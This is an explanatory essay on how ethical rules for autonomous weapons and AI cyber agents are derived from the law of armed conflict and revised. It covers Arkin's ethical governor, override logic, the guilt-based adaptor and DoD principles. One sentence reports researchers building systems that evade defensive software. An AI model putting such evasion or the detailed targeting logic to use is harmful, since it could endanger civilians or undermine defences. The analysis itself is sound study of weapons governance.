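# Ethical rules for autonomous weapons and AI cyber systems: how they are drawn up and revised

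## What ethical rules for military machines are

Ethical rules for military machines are constraints on what a weapon or military software may do when it selects its own actions. Armed forces draw these rules mainly from the law of armed conflict and partly from the norms of the society that builds the machine. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customary rules that govern how wars are fought. Some ethical rules require people to test the system before fielding it, document its training data, and make sure somebody can switch it off. Others are machine rules, which the system itself applies as checks on each action before taking it.

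In *It's Time to Take Seriously the Machine Ethics of Autonomous and AI Cyber Systems*, Michael Hanna, an information warfare officer in the US Navy, distinguished between principles for developing and using military AI and rules for the systems themselves. It was published by AFCEA, an American association of military communications and cyber specialists. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had just approved five principles for military AI, and Hanna thought them an excellent framework for developing and using it. He then asked what rules the systems themselves would follow, which the five principles leave open. The makers of a defensive program with flawless documentation, a thorough test record and a working off switch would still have to decide what it does when the quickest way to stop an intruder is to cut off a hospital's network.

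Computer scientists had made a similar distinction years before. The Wikipedia article *Machine ethics* quotes the announcement of a 2005 symposium, whose organisers said earlier research had mostly dealt with people's responsible and irresponsible use of technology. They called for "adding an ethical dimension to at least some machines". Hanna's contribution was to press this point with military readers while the Pentagon was concentrating on how people use the technology.

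Hanna wrote the essay in early 2020. The April 2020 contents page of SIGNAL, AFCEA's magazine, lists it, and he probably finished it some weeks earlier. He describes the Board's vote as recent and does not mention the Pentagon's adoption of the principles. Adamczyk (2020), in *Pentagon adopts ethics for artificial intelligence use*, reported that adoption on 24 February, four months after the Board made its recommendations.

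### The case for an ethical life cycle

Hanna thinks that even a good set of machine rules needs an ethical life cycle, a way of revising the rules over time as national circumstances and personal beliefs change. He gives the idea one sentence and does not specify the stages of revision, how often it should happen or which office would be in charge. Readers have to look for support in the rest of the essay, which is mostly about where ethical beliefs come from.

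Hanna cites Edmond Byrne of University College Cork, who lists six ethical influences: personal morals, law, the ethos of professional peers, organisational culture, societal culture and other professional considerations. These influences can conflict within a single project, since the officer who states a requirement and the programmer who codes it may share a country but differ in profession and employer. Hanna adds that no two countries have the same culture, nor do any two organisations within one country, and that these differences may affect how programmers write autonomous systems and how the systems behave. Officers also read Clausewitz, Sun Tzu, Corbett or Jomini, depending on the country, and form their own interpretations of limited and total war. Hanna expects that some of those interpretations will eventually be built into the code of cyber agents.

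A coded constraint stays the same until somebody edits it, even as beliefs and circumstances change without anyone deciding that they should. A constraint that matched the views of a country's officers and lawmakers when it went into service may not match them five years later, and the system will keep applying it without any sign of a fault.

This is plausible as a description but less useful as a guide to what the rules should be. A reading of Clausewitz can shape a program, but that does not mean it should, and Hanna offers no case in which a change of belief altered the rules of a fielded system. Revision can loosen the rules as well as tighten them, since a country that feels threatened may want its machines to hold back less. Hanna is fairly open about how much remains to be done. He first wants agreement on a definition of machine ethics that policy makers and citizens can accept.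 The next questions are how to program ethical beliefs, how to keep the programmers' biases out, and who or what is responsible when a system acts wrongly.

What a national change of heart cannot do is lower the minimum that the law of armed conflict sets.

### The principles in the treaty text

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, contains much of that minimum. According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so its rules apply to American forces only where they are also customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as binding. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) sets out five principles: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour. Hanna's list has the first four.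 Neither lists precautions in attack separately, which is awkward because they are the part of the law most like a procedure a machine could run.

Necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, within the limits set by the rest of the law. Article 52 of the Protocol applies this principle in its test for a military objective. An object qualifies if by its nature, location, purpose or use it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it "offers a definite military advantage". Both conditions must hold at the time of the attack. A bridge may qualify while an armoured column depends on it but not a week later, so a target list stored in a machine can go out of date.

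The principle of humanity forbids causing suffering, injury or destruction that is not necessary for a legitimate military purpose. None of the targeting articles defines it by name, but several are based on it. Article 51 gives civilians general protection against the dangers of military operations, and Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare them.

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

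Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what could be expected when the commander ordered the attack, so an attack that kills nobody can still be unlawful, and heavy civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach.

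Article 57 then turns these principles into duties for those who plan or decide upon an attack:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods that avoid incidental civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack that would fail the proportionality test;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive;
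- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

A speaker at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's 2021 Sanremo Roundtable (IIHL, 2021) described the duty to take precautions as continuous, usually lasting until the attack takes place and sometimes continuing during it. For a machine, a single check at launch will therefore often be too little. The speaker said the duty falls on people with the authority and practical ability to carry it out. The speaker also noted that some states have declared certain precautions relevant only from a given level of command upwards, but saw no basis in the text for that limit.

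The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges that states and lawyers still disagree about which precautions are "feasible", and that the importance and urgency of destroying a target may affect what counts as feasible. *Principle of precautions*, in the law toolkit of NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), adds that the law requires more care as the risk to civilians increases.

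Hanna's summary is loose compared with these texts. He writes that distinction "proposes that agreed upon rules of war are in place" and that proportionality ensures that a military uses only the force necessary to achieve an objective. An officer with legal training would supply what these definitions leave out, but programmers would have to write it into a program.

Hanna's wording of proportionality can give a different result from the treaty rule. Suppose an enemy radar stands next to an occupied block of flats, and planners expect the smallest warhead that can destroy the radar to kill eight residents. A machine rule built on Hanna's wording would permit the strike because it uses the least force that does the job. The treaty rule requires comparing the eight expected deaths with the military advantage of depriving the enemy's air defence of the radar, and might forbid the strike. If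 the radar stood in an empty desert, Hanna's wording would forbid a second missile where one would do, but the treaty's proportionality rule would forbid nothing because no civilians are nearby. Hanna's wording is therefore too permissive in the first case and too strict in the second. Adjusting a threshold would not fix this, because the rule measures force instead of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. His version of distinction is even worse, because it contains no test that a program could apply to a target.

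Exact wording can matter even in a rule about a painted sign. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and allows states to mark them with three bright orange circles. A camera can detect the circles, but the duty to protect these sites applies even when the sign is absent. A programmer who codes a weapon to hold fire when it detects the circles and proceed when it doesn't has therefore broken the rule by treating unmarked sites as unprotected.

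### Autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber agents

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is an example already in service. According to *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, Iron Dome's radar detects and identifies an object, and the system then uses data such as direction and speed to determine whether the object is a viable target. That second step applies a machine rule, which an engineer would more likely call a filter.

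Whether a weapon meets the definition can be open to argument. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The entry classes the gun as fully autonomous because, once activated, it both selects and engages targets. But its commander can switch it off, which makes it resemble semi-autonomous systems, in which a person remains a crucial part and can always step in. The entry treats the difference between the two categories as one of degree. In practice, a human supervisor may have the power to intervene but be far too slow to use it. A weapon can also meet the definition with almost no rules, as the sentry gun does by checking only whether something is moving inside the area.

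An autonomous cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive or offensive actions on computer networks without a human approving each one. Hanna names Cylance, Darktrace and AI2, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as examples of AI cyber defence. Darktrace, a commercial product, fits the definition only when the customer lets it act against a suspected intrusion by itself, rather than just alert an analyst who decides what to do. For attack, Hanna cites researchers at the company Endgame and the University of Virginia who built systems to evade defensive software. He reports that they "evaded detection by 16 percent" but gives no baseline, so the number is hard to interpret. He expects AI cyber systems to end up fighting one another across borders, each under its own country's rules, and sketches five laws for the defensive ones.

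### From treaty to machine rule

A treaty rule such as Article 57 passes through several layers of national decisions before it is written into a machine's code, and different people control each layer.

| Layer | Who can change it | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and ratification | A decade or more |
| Custom | States collectively, through practice they accept as law | Years to generations |
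| National manual | A defence ministry and its lawyers | Every few years |
| Rules of engagement | Government and senior commanders | Days to months |
| Mission order | The commander of the operation | Hours to days |
| Machine rule | Whoever controls the software, in the force or at the manufacturer | Minutes to edit, much longer to test and install |

The paces for the bottom three layers are estimates because governments seldom publish their rules of engagement, let alone the history of changes to them. The upper layers have a public record. For example, the duty to verify a target is set out in the Protocol, which the United Nations traces back to three reports on gaps in the law that the Secretary-General made between 1969 and 1971. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened government experts in 1971 but was criticised for inviting only about 40 governments. It held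 a second meeting in 1972, to which about 70 governments sent representatives, and then drafted the text. States adopted the Protocol in 1977, and the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) gives 7 December 1978 as the date it came into force, nine years after the first report. The wider principle of precautions first appeared in a Hague convention of 1907 and is now binding as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

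A national manual sets out for a state's forces how their government interprets the law. The Pentagon revised its manual on 31 July 2023, the third set of changes since 2015, and added a section on feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. It also recognised a presumption that persons and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise, and promised further updates. The revision probably didn't change much further down the chain of command. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, found the new interpretation of the law significant but the guidance on implementing it confusing.

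The rest of this example is invented. Rules of engagement, a state's own orders on when its forces may use force, might require two independent sources to confirm that a vehicle is military before forces attack it. These rules may be stricter than the law but may not permit anything the law forbids. A mission order then sets the authorised scope, which is the targets, area, time and actions permitted to the system. For example, a drone may attack two listed types of rocket launcher inside a square ten kilometres across, between four and six in the morning. The machine rule at the lowest level could permit the attack if radar and camera each classify the object as a listed launcher with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the position and time fall within the order. Otherwise, the drone would hold fire.

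When the treaty rule is turned into code, "everything feasible" becomes two sensors and a threshold of 0.95. That number appears in no treaty. An engineer or a programme office chose it, perhaps for good reasons, and the choice is one of the points where Hanna's professional habits and organisational cultures shape the rule. If a commander has an hour to spare and a second reconnaissance drone, Article 57 requires more verification of the target because more is feasible, but the coded rule is still satisfied at 0.95. When lawyers rewrite the manual, the drone keeps its old threshold until someone with the authority to change the code notices the connection.

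People disagree about who should write these rules and on what basis. Some roboticists would build the law of armed conflict into the machine using an ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action against coded constraints and blocks those that fail. Others would rely mainly on people and procedures. They would set a human judgement standard, which requires a stated degree of human control over force, and require tests and legal reviews before a weapon enters service. A smaller group of researchers would ask people for their moral judgements and derive the machine's rules from the answers. Those who do not trust any government to restrain itself want international limits that one state cannot change alone.

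## Writing the law of armed conflict into the machine

The ethical governor comes from the laboratory of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, his laboratory spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policy makers, the second designing the system, and the third building and testing a prototype. The magazine said it was unclear whether or when the Pentagon intended to use the result.

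### The case for a law-abiding robot

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin hypothesizes that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. On this view, a robot that sometimes broke the law of armed conflict would still be an improvement if soldiers in its place would break it more often. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Arkin gave six reasons to expect robots to behave more ethically than soldiers.

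The most persuasive argument is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and if the car does carry a bomb, the army loses a robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, concluded that nobody could then use the robot's self-defence to justify or excuse civilian deaths. They would still let a robot fire to defend soldiers under attack, so a robot with soldiers behind it at the checkpoint would face the same problem.

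Robots also lack the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. Arkin adds another human weakness, scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He says it probably contributed when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also argues that robots will eventually have better sensors, that they can combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and that a robot working alongside soldiers could report any violations it recorded, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

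These reasons are not equally strong. Machines do lack fear, but better sensors are a forecast, and an unarmed robot could also report violations. Self-sacrifice is a design choice that, as Arkin and his co-authors admit, builders may not make, and an army that has paid a great deal for a vehicle may well want it to shoot first. The comparison also depends on robots recognising targets reliably, which Arkin's team assumed while conceding that it was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Nobody can yet say whether a robot would break the law less often than soldiers do, because the team tested its prototypes only in simulation, on scenarios it had written itself, which cannot provide a violation rate to compare with that of soldiers.

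### How the governor grants permission to fire

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016; first published in 2012) describes the governor as an add-on component between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor either allows the command or replaces it with an acceptable one, which may be to do nothing. In the team's tests, the controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it recognised, so all restraint had to come from the governor.

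Perception software first assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. Planners set a threshold for each class before the mission. If the score clears the threshold, the target counts as "discriminated", meaning it has passed the identification part of distinction. If not, the robot is not allowed to fire, but it can move closer or look again.

Another module turns sensor data, maps and mission parameters into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the designated kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". The governor recomputes these statements every time the controller proposes an action and tests them against its constraints. Prohibitions on firing come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, while obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. The prototype kept the legal constraints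 in a long-term store, where any change needed two-key authorisation, and the constraints for a particular mission in a short-term store. This separation makes sense because treaties change more slowly than mission orders.

Every constraint has a description for human readers and a logical formula for the machine, and the two can differ. One description in the prototype forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. Its formula is true when the robot has discriminated a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The formula therefore extends protection to everything near the building, including enemy soldiers. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as close. The rule is permissible because machine rules may be stricter than the law, but it looks like a programmer's decision rather than a commander's.

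The published algorithm condenses into one condition for permission to fire:

$$F = A \land N \land R \land D \land \lnot(p_1 \lor \dots \lor p_m) \land (o_1 \lor \dots \lor o_n) \land H$$

*A* means that the mission authorises lethal force, *N* that military necessity exists, *R* that a person has accepted responsibility, and *D* that the robot has discriminated the target. Each *p* is an active prohibition and each *o* an active obligation. *H* means that the software has found a weapon and a release point with acceptable expected harm. The robot may fire only if every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true and all the other conditions hold.

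Arkin and colleagues deliberately required an obligation, although the law itself hardly ever orders anyone to attack. They thought permission alone was inadequate and wanted a person to have stated in advance what the robot should attack and where. A robot built this way does not attack a lawful target unless an order covers it, which keeps it inside its authorised scope and makes it easier to trace an attack back to whoever wrote the order.

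Two targets from the team's simulations illustrate the condition. One is a convoy of enemy vehicles with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The other is a group of enemy fighters at a funeral, based loosely on a September 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters in a cemetery.

| Condition | Convoy | Funeral |
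|---|---|---|
| Authority, necessity, responsibility | True | True |
| Target discriminated | True | True |
| Every prohibition false | True | False, because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark |
| At least one obligation true | True, because the orders say to engage convoys | Not reached |
| Acceptable weapon and release point | True, after a search | Not reached |
| Result | Fire | Hold fire and tell the commander which constraint applied |

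For the convoy, most of the work is searching for a weapon and release point. The team gave the simulated drone guided bombs and four missiles, and invented statistics for each. A bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile had only a 20 percent chance, but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet.

The search starts with the most effective weapon and tries the release points from which it would destroy the target. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, such as one where the blast would damage the hospital, and keeps the point with the lowest expected harm. It then checks that harm against a table of limits, which depend on the target's importance on a scale from one to five. The convoy was at level two, where the table allows low civilian harm but not medium or high. At level five it allows even high harm.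 If the bomb's best release point had failed this test, the search would have moved on to a weaker weapon, and if every weapon had failed, the drone would have held fire. Instead, the search found a release point for a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

A table that sets harm against importance is closer to the treaty rule on proportionality than Hanna's wording, which requires only the least force that does the job. But the search stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is acceptable, so in this case it never checked whether missiles could have stopped the convoy and spared the taxi. Four missiles would have had about a 59 percent chance of success if their outcomes were independent, and a commander might reasonably have preferred the bomb. Article 57 still calls for that comparison when choosing the means of attack. A programmer could fix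 the loop in an afternoon by making it check every weapon before choosing, but someone with legal training would first have to read the loop and notice the problem.

The simulations do establish that the software applied its constraints as written to targets it had already recognised correctly. Arkin has not claimed much more than this. In the conclusion of his original technical report from 2007, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Ten years later, in the paper for UNODA, he still put battlefield use of ethical software "a decade or two away".

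The governor will also enforce whatever rules people load into it. Arkin's paper describes a version that uses rules from occupational therapy manuals, for a small humanoid robot that intervenes when the relationship between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver starts to go wrong. A government could likewise load very permissive rules for a war.

### Overrides and the responsibility advisor

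An operator can overrule the governor's decision to allow or block an attack. To stop an attack, the operator acts directly from the console, without first giving or reading an explanation. Forcing a blocked attack is much slower. The operator sees each prohibition the attack would violate, with the reasoning behind it, and must tick them off one at a time. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then send separate codes, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

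Arkin and colleagues took the case for such an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought a statesman facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. They wanted people to make that decision, and regarded an overridden robot as an extension of the soldiers controlling it. They also thought it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could only err towards not firing.

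Their design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override using an exclusive-or, so an active override flips whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the drone. A few seconds later the target drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, it flips that refusal into permission, and the operator's emergency stop releases the weapon. The two-code procedure might catch this, but only if the software runs it again after every change in the governor's decision. A separate stop signal that always blocks fire would be safer.

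The responsibility advisor is the part of the design that a person uses before the mission. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and the system checks that they may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows each obligation to fire in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one by one.
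4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

The fourth step matters for revising rules, because a changed prohibition reaches the person in charge as well as the machine.

The advisor is also a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must answer for a possible war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine did. The advisor records the name of a responsible person, which helps an investigator. But Sparrow's objection was that blaming that person would be unfair, and completing a checklist does not make the machine's behaviour any easier to control.

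To test the advisor, an experimenter played a new user and tried to set up two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other came from video footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents and the pilot was then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right duties in both cases, including those towards prisoners and the wounded. The team left it to later experiments to test whether reading these duties makes operators follow the law more closely.

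### The ethical adaptor

After each attack, a second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the civilian harm that the robot and nearby troops observe with the harm the governor predicted. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the adaptor adds points to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt". They note that the robot feels nothing and that the word only labels a variable. Criticism from operators can also raise the total.

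The update rule comes from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + a(\beta - \theta), \qquad \beta = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_k + \tau$$

*V* is the running total. Each subscripted *β* measures one kind of harm, and *σ* is its weight. The operator's input supplies *τ*, and *θ* is a threshold fixed for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

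In the team's example, a simulated helicopter on a mission of medium importance drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's own sensors show a badly damaged building. The calculation leaves out *θ* and *τ*. It gives each death a weight of 1, the underestimate of civilian casualties a weight of 50 and the underestimate of damage a weight of 25, with both underestimates counted as one step:

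$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

Each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. A total of 57.75 is over the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again causes more civilian casualties than predicted, which raises the total to the maximum of 100. It then loses the use of all its weapons, although it could still fly reconnaissance.

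Errors in predicting harm add far more to this total than the harm itself. The two deaths contribute 1.5 points, the misjudged casualties 37.5 and the misjudged building 18.75. If a strike killed ten civilians, exactly as predicted, the robot's own assessment would add nothing to the total, because the adaptor only starts counting when the harm exceeds the prediction. The governor is meant to block such a strike. The total also depends on the importance of the mission. The same bomb would have scored 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. The team says it chose the weights arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works.

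The printed calculation has another term for friendly casualties, which carry an infinite weight so that a single one raises the total to the maximum. There were none, so the term was zero times infinity, which the team counted as zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number", and a test of whether "not a number" exceeds a limit returns false. A program that used the formula as printed could therefore leave every weapon switched on for the rest of the mission.

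During a mission the total can only rise, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin's team wanted the robot to become less destructive whenever its predictions proved unreliable. If the total could also fall, a few clean strikes would let the robot use its bombs again, even if it still had the bad map that made it misjudge an earlier blast. The formula gives a negative number whenever *θ* is larger than *β*, so the software needs a separate rule that ignores negative results to keep the total from falling. Once the total reaches the maximum, the weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission or an operator has taken responsibility for switching them back on.

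Responsibility is another reason to keep the adaptor from loosening constraints on its own. Arkin and colleagues wanted operators to know which constraints they were accepting, so they ruled out changing the constraints through learning during a mission and required the system to explain any change before the next mission. The adaptor is the part of the design closest to Hanna's ethical life cycle, but it can only tighten constraints, and only in response to one kind of event. The team also planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it.

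### Coding the plan, or only the clearest prohibitions

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, do much of the checking before the vehicle leaves. They divide control of an unmanned vehicle into three levels that a naval officer would recognise. The lowest level moves the vehicle, the tactical level runs scripted tasks such as searching an area, and the strategic level does what the captain of a crewed ship would do. Most ethical constraints belong at the strategic level.

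A mission at that level is a flow chart of phases. Each phase can end in success, failure or an exception, including when the vehicle is about to violate an ethical constraint. The team describes its missions with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things a mission can contain and how they may relate, so that software can check a plan for gaps and contradictions. In one mission, the vehicle finds a merchant ship and follows it and the boats around it from beyond small-arms range. The chart has exits for low fuel, lost communications and losing track of the vessels, and it makes the use of lethal force depend on human orders.

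The advantage over Arkin's governor is that people can examine the whole plan in advance. A chart with twenty phases and three exits from each has sixty arrows, and an officer can check where each one leads. But somebody has to foresee each situation and add it to the chart.

The team tested its approach on searches by unmanned undersea vehicles. According to Arkin's summary for UNODA, the system kept the vehicle out of forbidden areas and still achieved the mission's goals. This is evidence that a plan can still work under constraints. But a forbidden area is about the easiest constraint to follow, because the vehicle only has to know its own position. The test did not show whether a system could tell a civilian from a combatant.

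Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, proposed coding much less of the law. They would leave the decision to attack with people and give the weapon a short list of clear prohibitions. The weapon would abort a human-ordered strike if it unexpectedly detected a red cross or another protected emblem in the target area. They call this "minimally just AI", in contrast to ambitious designs like Arkin's that try to cover the law as a whole.

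The two designs behave differently when the software fails to recognise something. Arkin's robot needs a positive identification before it can fire, so it does not fire at a target it cannot identify. The minimal weapon attacks unless it detects an emblem, so it does not protect a hospital whose rooftop cross is too faded to detect. That would be unacceptable in a weapon that chose its own targets, for the same reason that such a weapon should not assume it may attack a dam because the dam is unmarked. In a weapon that a person has already aimed, the hospital is no worse off than it would be with an ordinary missile, and a hospital with a visible cross is much better off. The drawback is that the weapon will abort some attacks on lawful targets, either because of a false detection or because the enemy has painted crosses on its ammunition trucks. A convincing test would measure how often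 the detector finds real emblems at the speed and distance of a strike, through smoke and from bad angles, and how often it aborts an attack when no emblem is present.

### Whether undecidability is an obstacle

All of these designs assume that a computer can work out whether its rules permit an action. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that in some situations no computer can, even with complete information and unlimited time. They build on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on for ever. No program can answer that question correctly in every case, and the proof is short:

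1. Suppose there were a program, Checker, that always gave the right answer.
2. Use it to build another program, Contrary. Given the code of any program, Contrary asks Checker whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own code. If it stops, Checker must have answered no, which was wrong. If it loops, Checker must have answered yes, which was also wrong.
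4. So Checker cannot exist.

From there they show that no program can always tell whether another program contains a harmful instruction that some input would trigger. The proof puts any program whose halting is in question inside a wrapper. The wrapper accepts an input of any length, simulates the program for that number of steps, and executes the harmful instruction only if the program has stopped by then. Some input triggers the instruction if the program eventually stops, and no input does if it runs forever. A perfect detector of harmful instructions would therefore solve the halting problem. The wrapper always finishes quickly, so the result holds even for programs that always halt.

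In the military example, self-driving cars and lorries travel in convoys, and terrorists tamper with the control software to cause crashes that kill hundreds. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the program. A drone must use deadly force if the program is malicious and must not if it is harmless. The theorem implies that no drone can make this decision correctly every time.

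A drone can hold fire when in doubt. It could run the program on one input after another. This search will eventually find a harmful instruction if there is one, but will never end if there isn't. A drone that fires only after finding such an instruction will never kill the passengers of a harmless convoy, although it may still be searching when a malicious convoy crashes. So the theorem rules out a machine that never makes either mistake, but not one that never attacks wrongly. Never attacking wrongly is enough to comply with most of the law of armed conflict, which forbids certain attacks and very rarely requires one.

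Englert and colleagues chose their examples so that doing nothing also causes harm. In another of them, a robot guard holds an engineer who may have hidden a trap in the software for a railway switch, and must release her if the code is clean. For some clean programs, the robot can never prove that the code is clean, so it holds an innocent woman for ever. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. If a rocket defence system holds fire, the rocket lands. The right to refuse is therefore a better answer for a system that attacks than for one that has to protect somebody.

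Even for a defensive system, though, the theorem rarely applies. It concerns arbitrary programs and inputs of unlimited length, whereas Arkin's governor evaluates a finite formula whose statements are already marked true or false, which a computer can always finish doing. The flow charts from the Naval Postgraduate School are finite as well. In both cases, the difficulty is establishing whether the statements are true, which depends on sensors and judgement rather than on computability. Englert and colleagues themselves say that the undecidable cases may be rare and contrived. The result matters more to autonomous cyber agents, which may routinely have to judge unknown programs. Limiting the length of inputs would make their question decidable in principle, but even 100-bit inputs would leave about 10³⁰ possibilities to try.

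Englert and colleagues also worry that a government could use the theorem to excuse a war crime by its machine as a provably unavoidable exception. This excuse fails for an unlawful attack, because no theorem requires a machine to fire.

They would prefer that nobody develop these weapons. If somebody does, they want the producer to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also want a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The halting problem rules out a method that works for every program, but the authority does not need one because it can refuse any program submitted without a proof. Researchers in Britain have worked on similar proofs for unmanned civilian aircraft. These check that the software picks the most ethical plan available under the rules of airmanship when fuel runs low or another aircraft flies erratically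 nearby.

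## Putting the rules on people and procedures

A proof can show that software meets its specification, but people must still write the specification, approve the weapon and decide when to switch it on. The US Department of Defense applies its ethical rules mainly to those people. The machine has to meet engineering requirements, such as staying inside a set area, and its makers and users are responsible for whether those requirements were good enough.

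The wording of the law supports this approach, since Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks bind persons rather than weapons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, puts the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. If a drone with an ethical governor hits a school, its commander cannot escape blame by pointing out that the governor allowed the strike.

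Judgement also depends on facts that a weapon may be unable to sense. Suppose a drone finds a listed type of rocket launcher in a farmyard. Its radar and camera both identify it, and the position and time fall within the mission order. The commander knows that the enemy retreated from the district last week, leaving behind launchers without rockets, and that families have since returned to the farm. Destroying the launcher would gain very little, so even light civilian harm might be excessive. An engineer could add a rule about abandoned launchers, but only after someone had thought of the case, and the rule would not cover the next unforeseen case.

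Unlike software, people can also be held accountable for a decision. A court martial can question an officer about what she knew and why she went ahead, and can punish her, which gives other officers a reason to be careful. Sparrow thought it unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous machine did. Supporters of procedures have a better reply to this than Arkin's signed checklist. They can argue that if testing has established how a weapon behaves and training has taught the commander its limits, she knowingly accepted the risk and can fairly be blamed. This argument is weaker if the testing or training was poor.

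Procedures cannot remove the need for machine rules. A commander who launches a drone on a two-hour search must use the information available before launch to judge whether to send it. For the next two hours, the drone's filter determines which vehicles it attacks. Good procedures can improve that filter or keep a bad one out of service, but the software still has to distinguish launchers from lorries.

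### The five principles and the six tenets

The Defense Innovation Board, whose members came largely from technology companies and universities, worked on its AI principles for fifteen months. It consulted specialists inside and outside government, held public listening sessions and voted on the principles in October 2019. The Pentagon edited the text before adopting it in a memo dated 21 February 2020, three days before the public announcement. The Board had wanted the department to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. The department instead made a commitment that is easier to keep, to minimise unintended bias, and left out any mention of harm.

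In the form that Directive 3000.09 repeats, the principles are:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
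- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers design each capability to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves.

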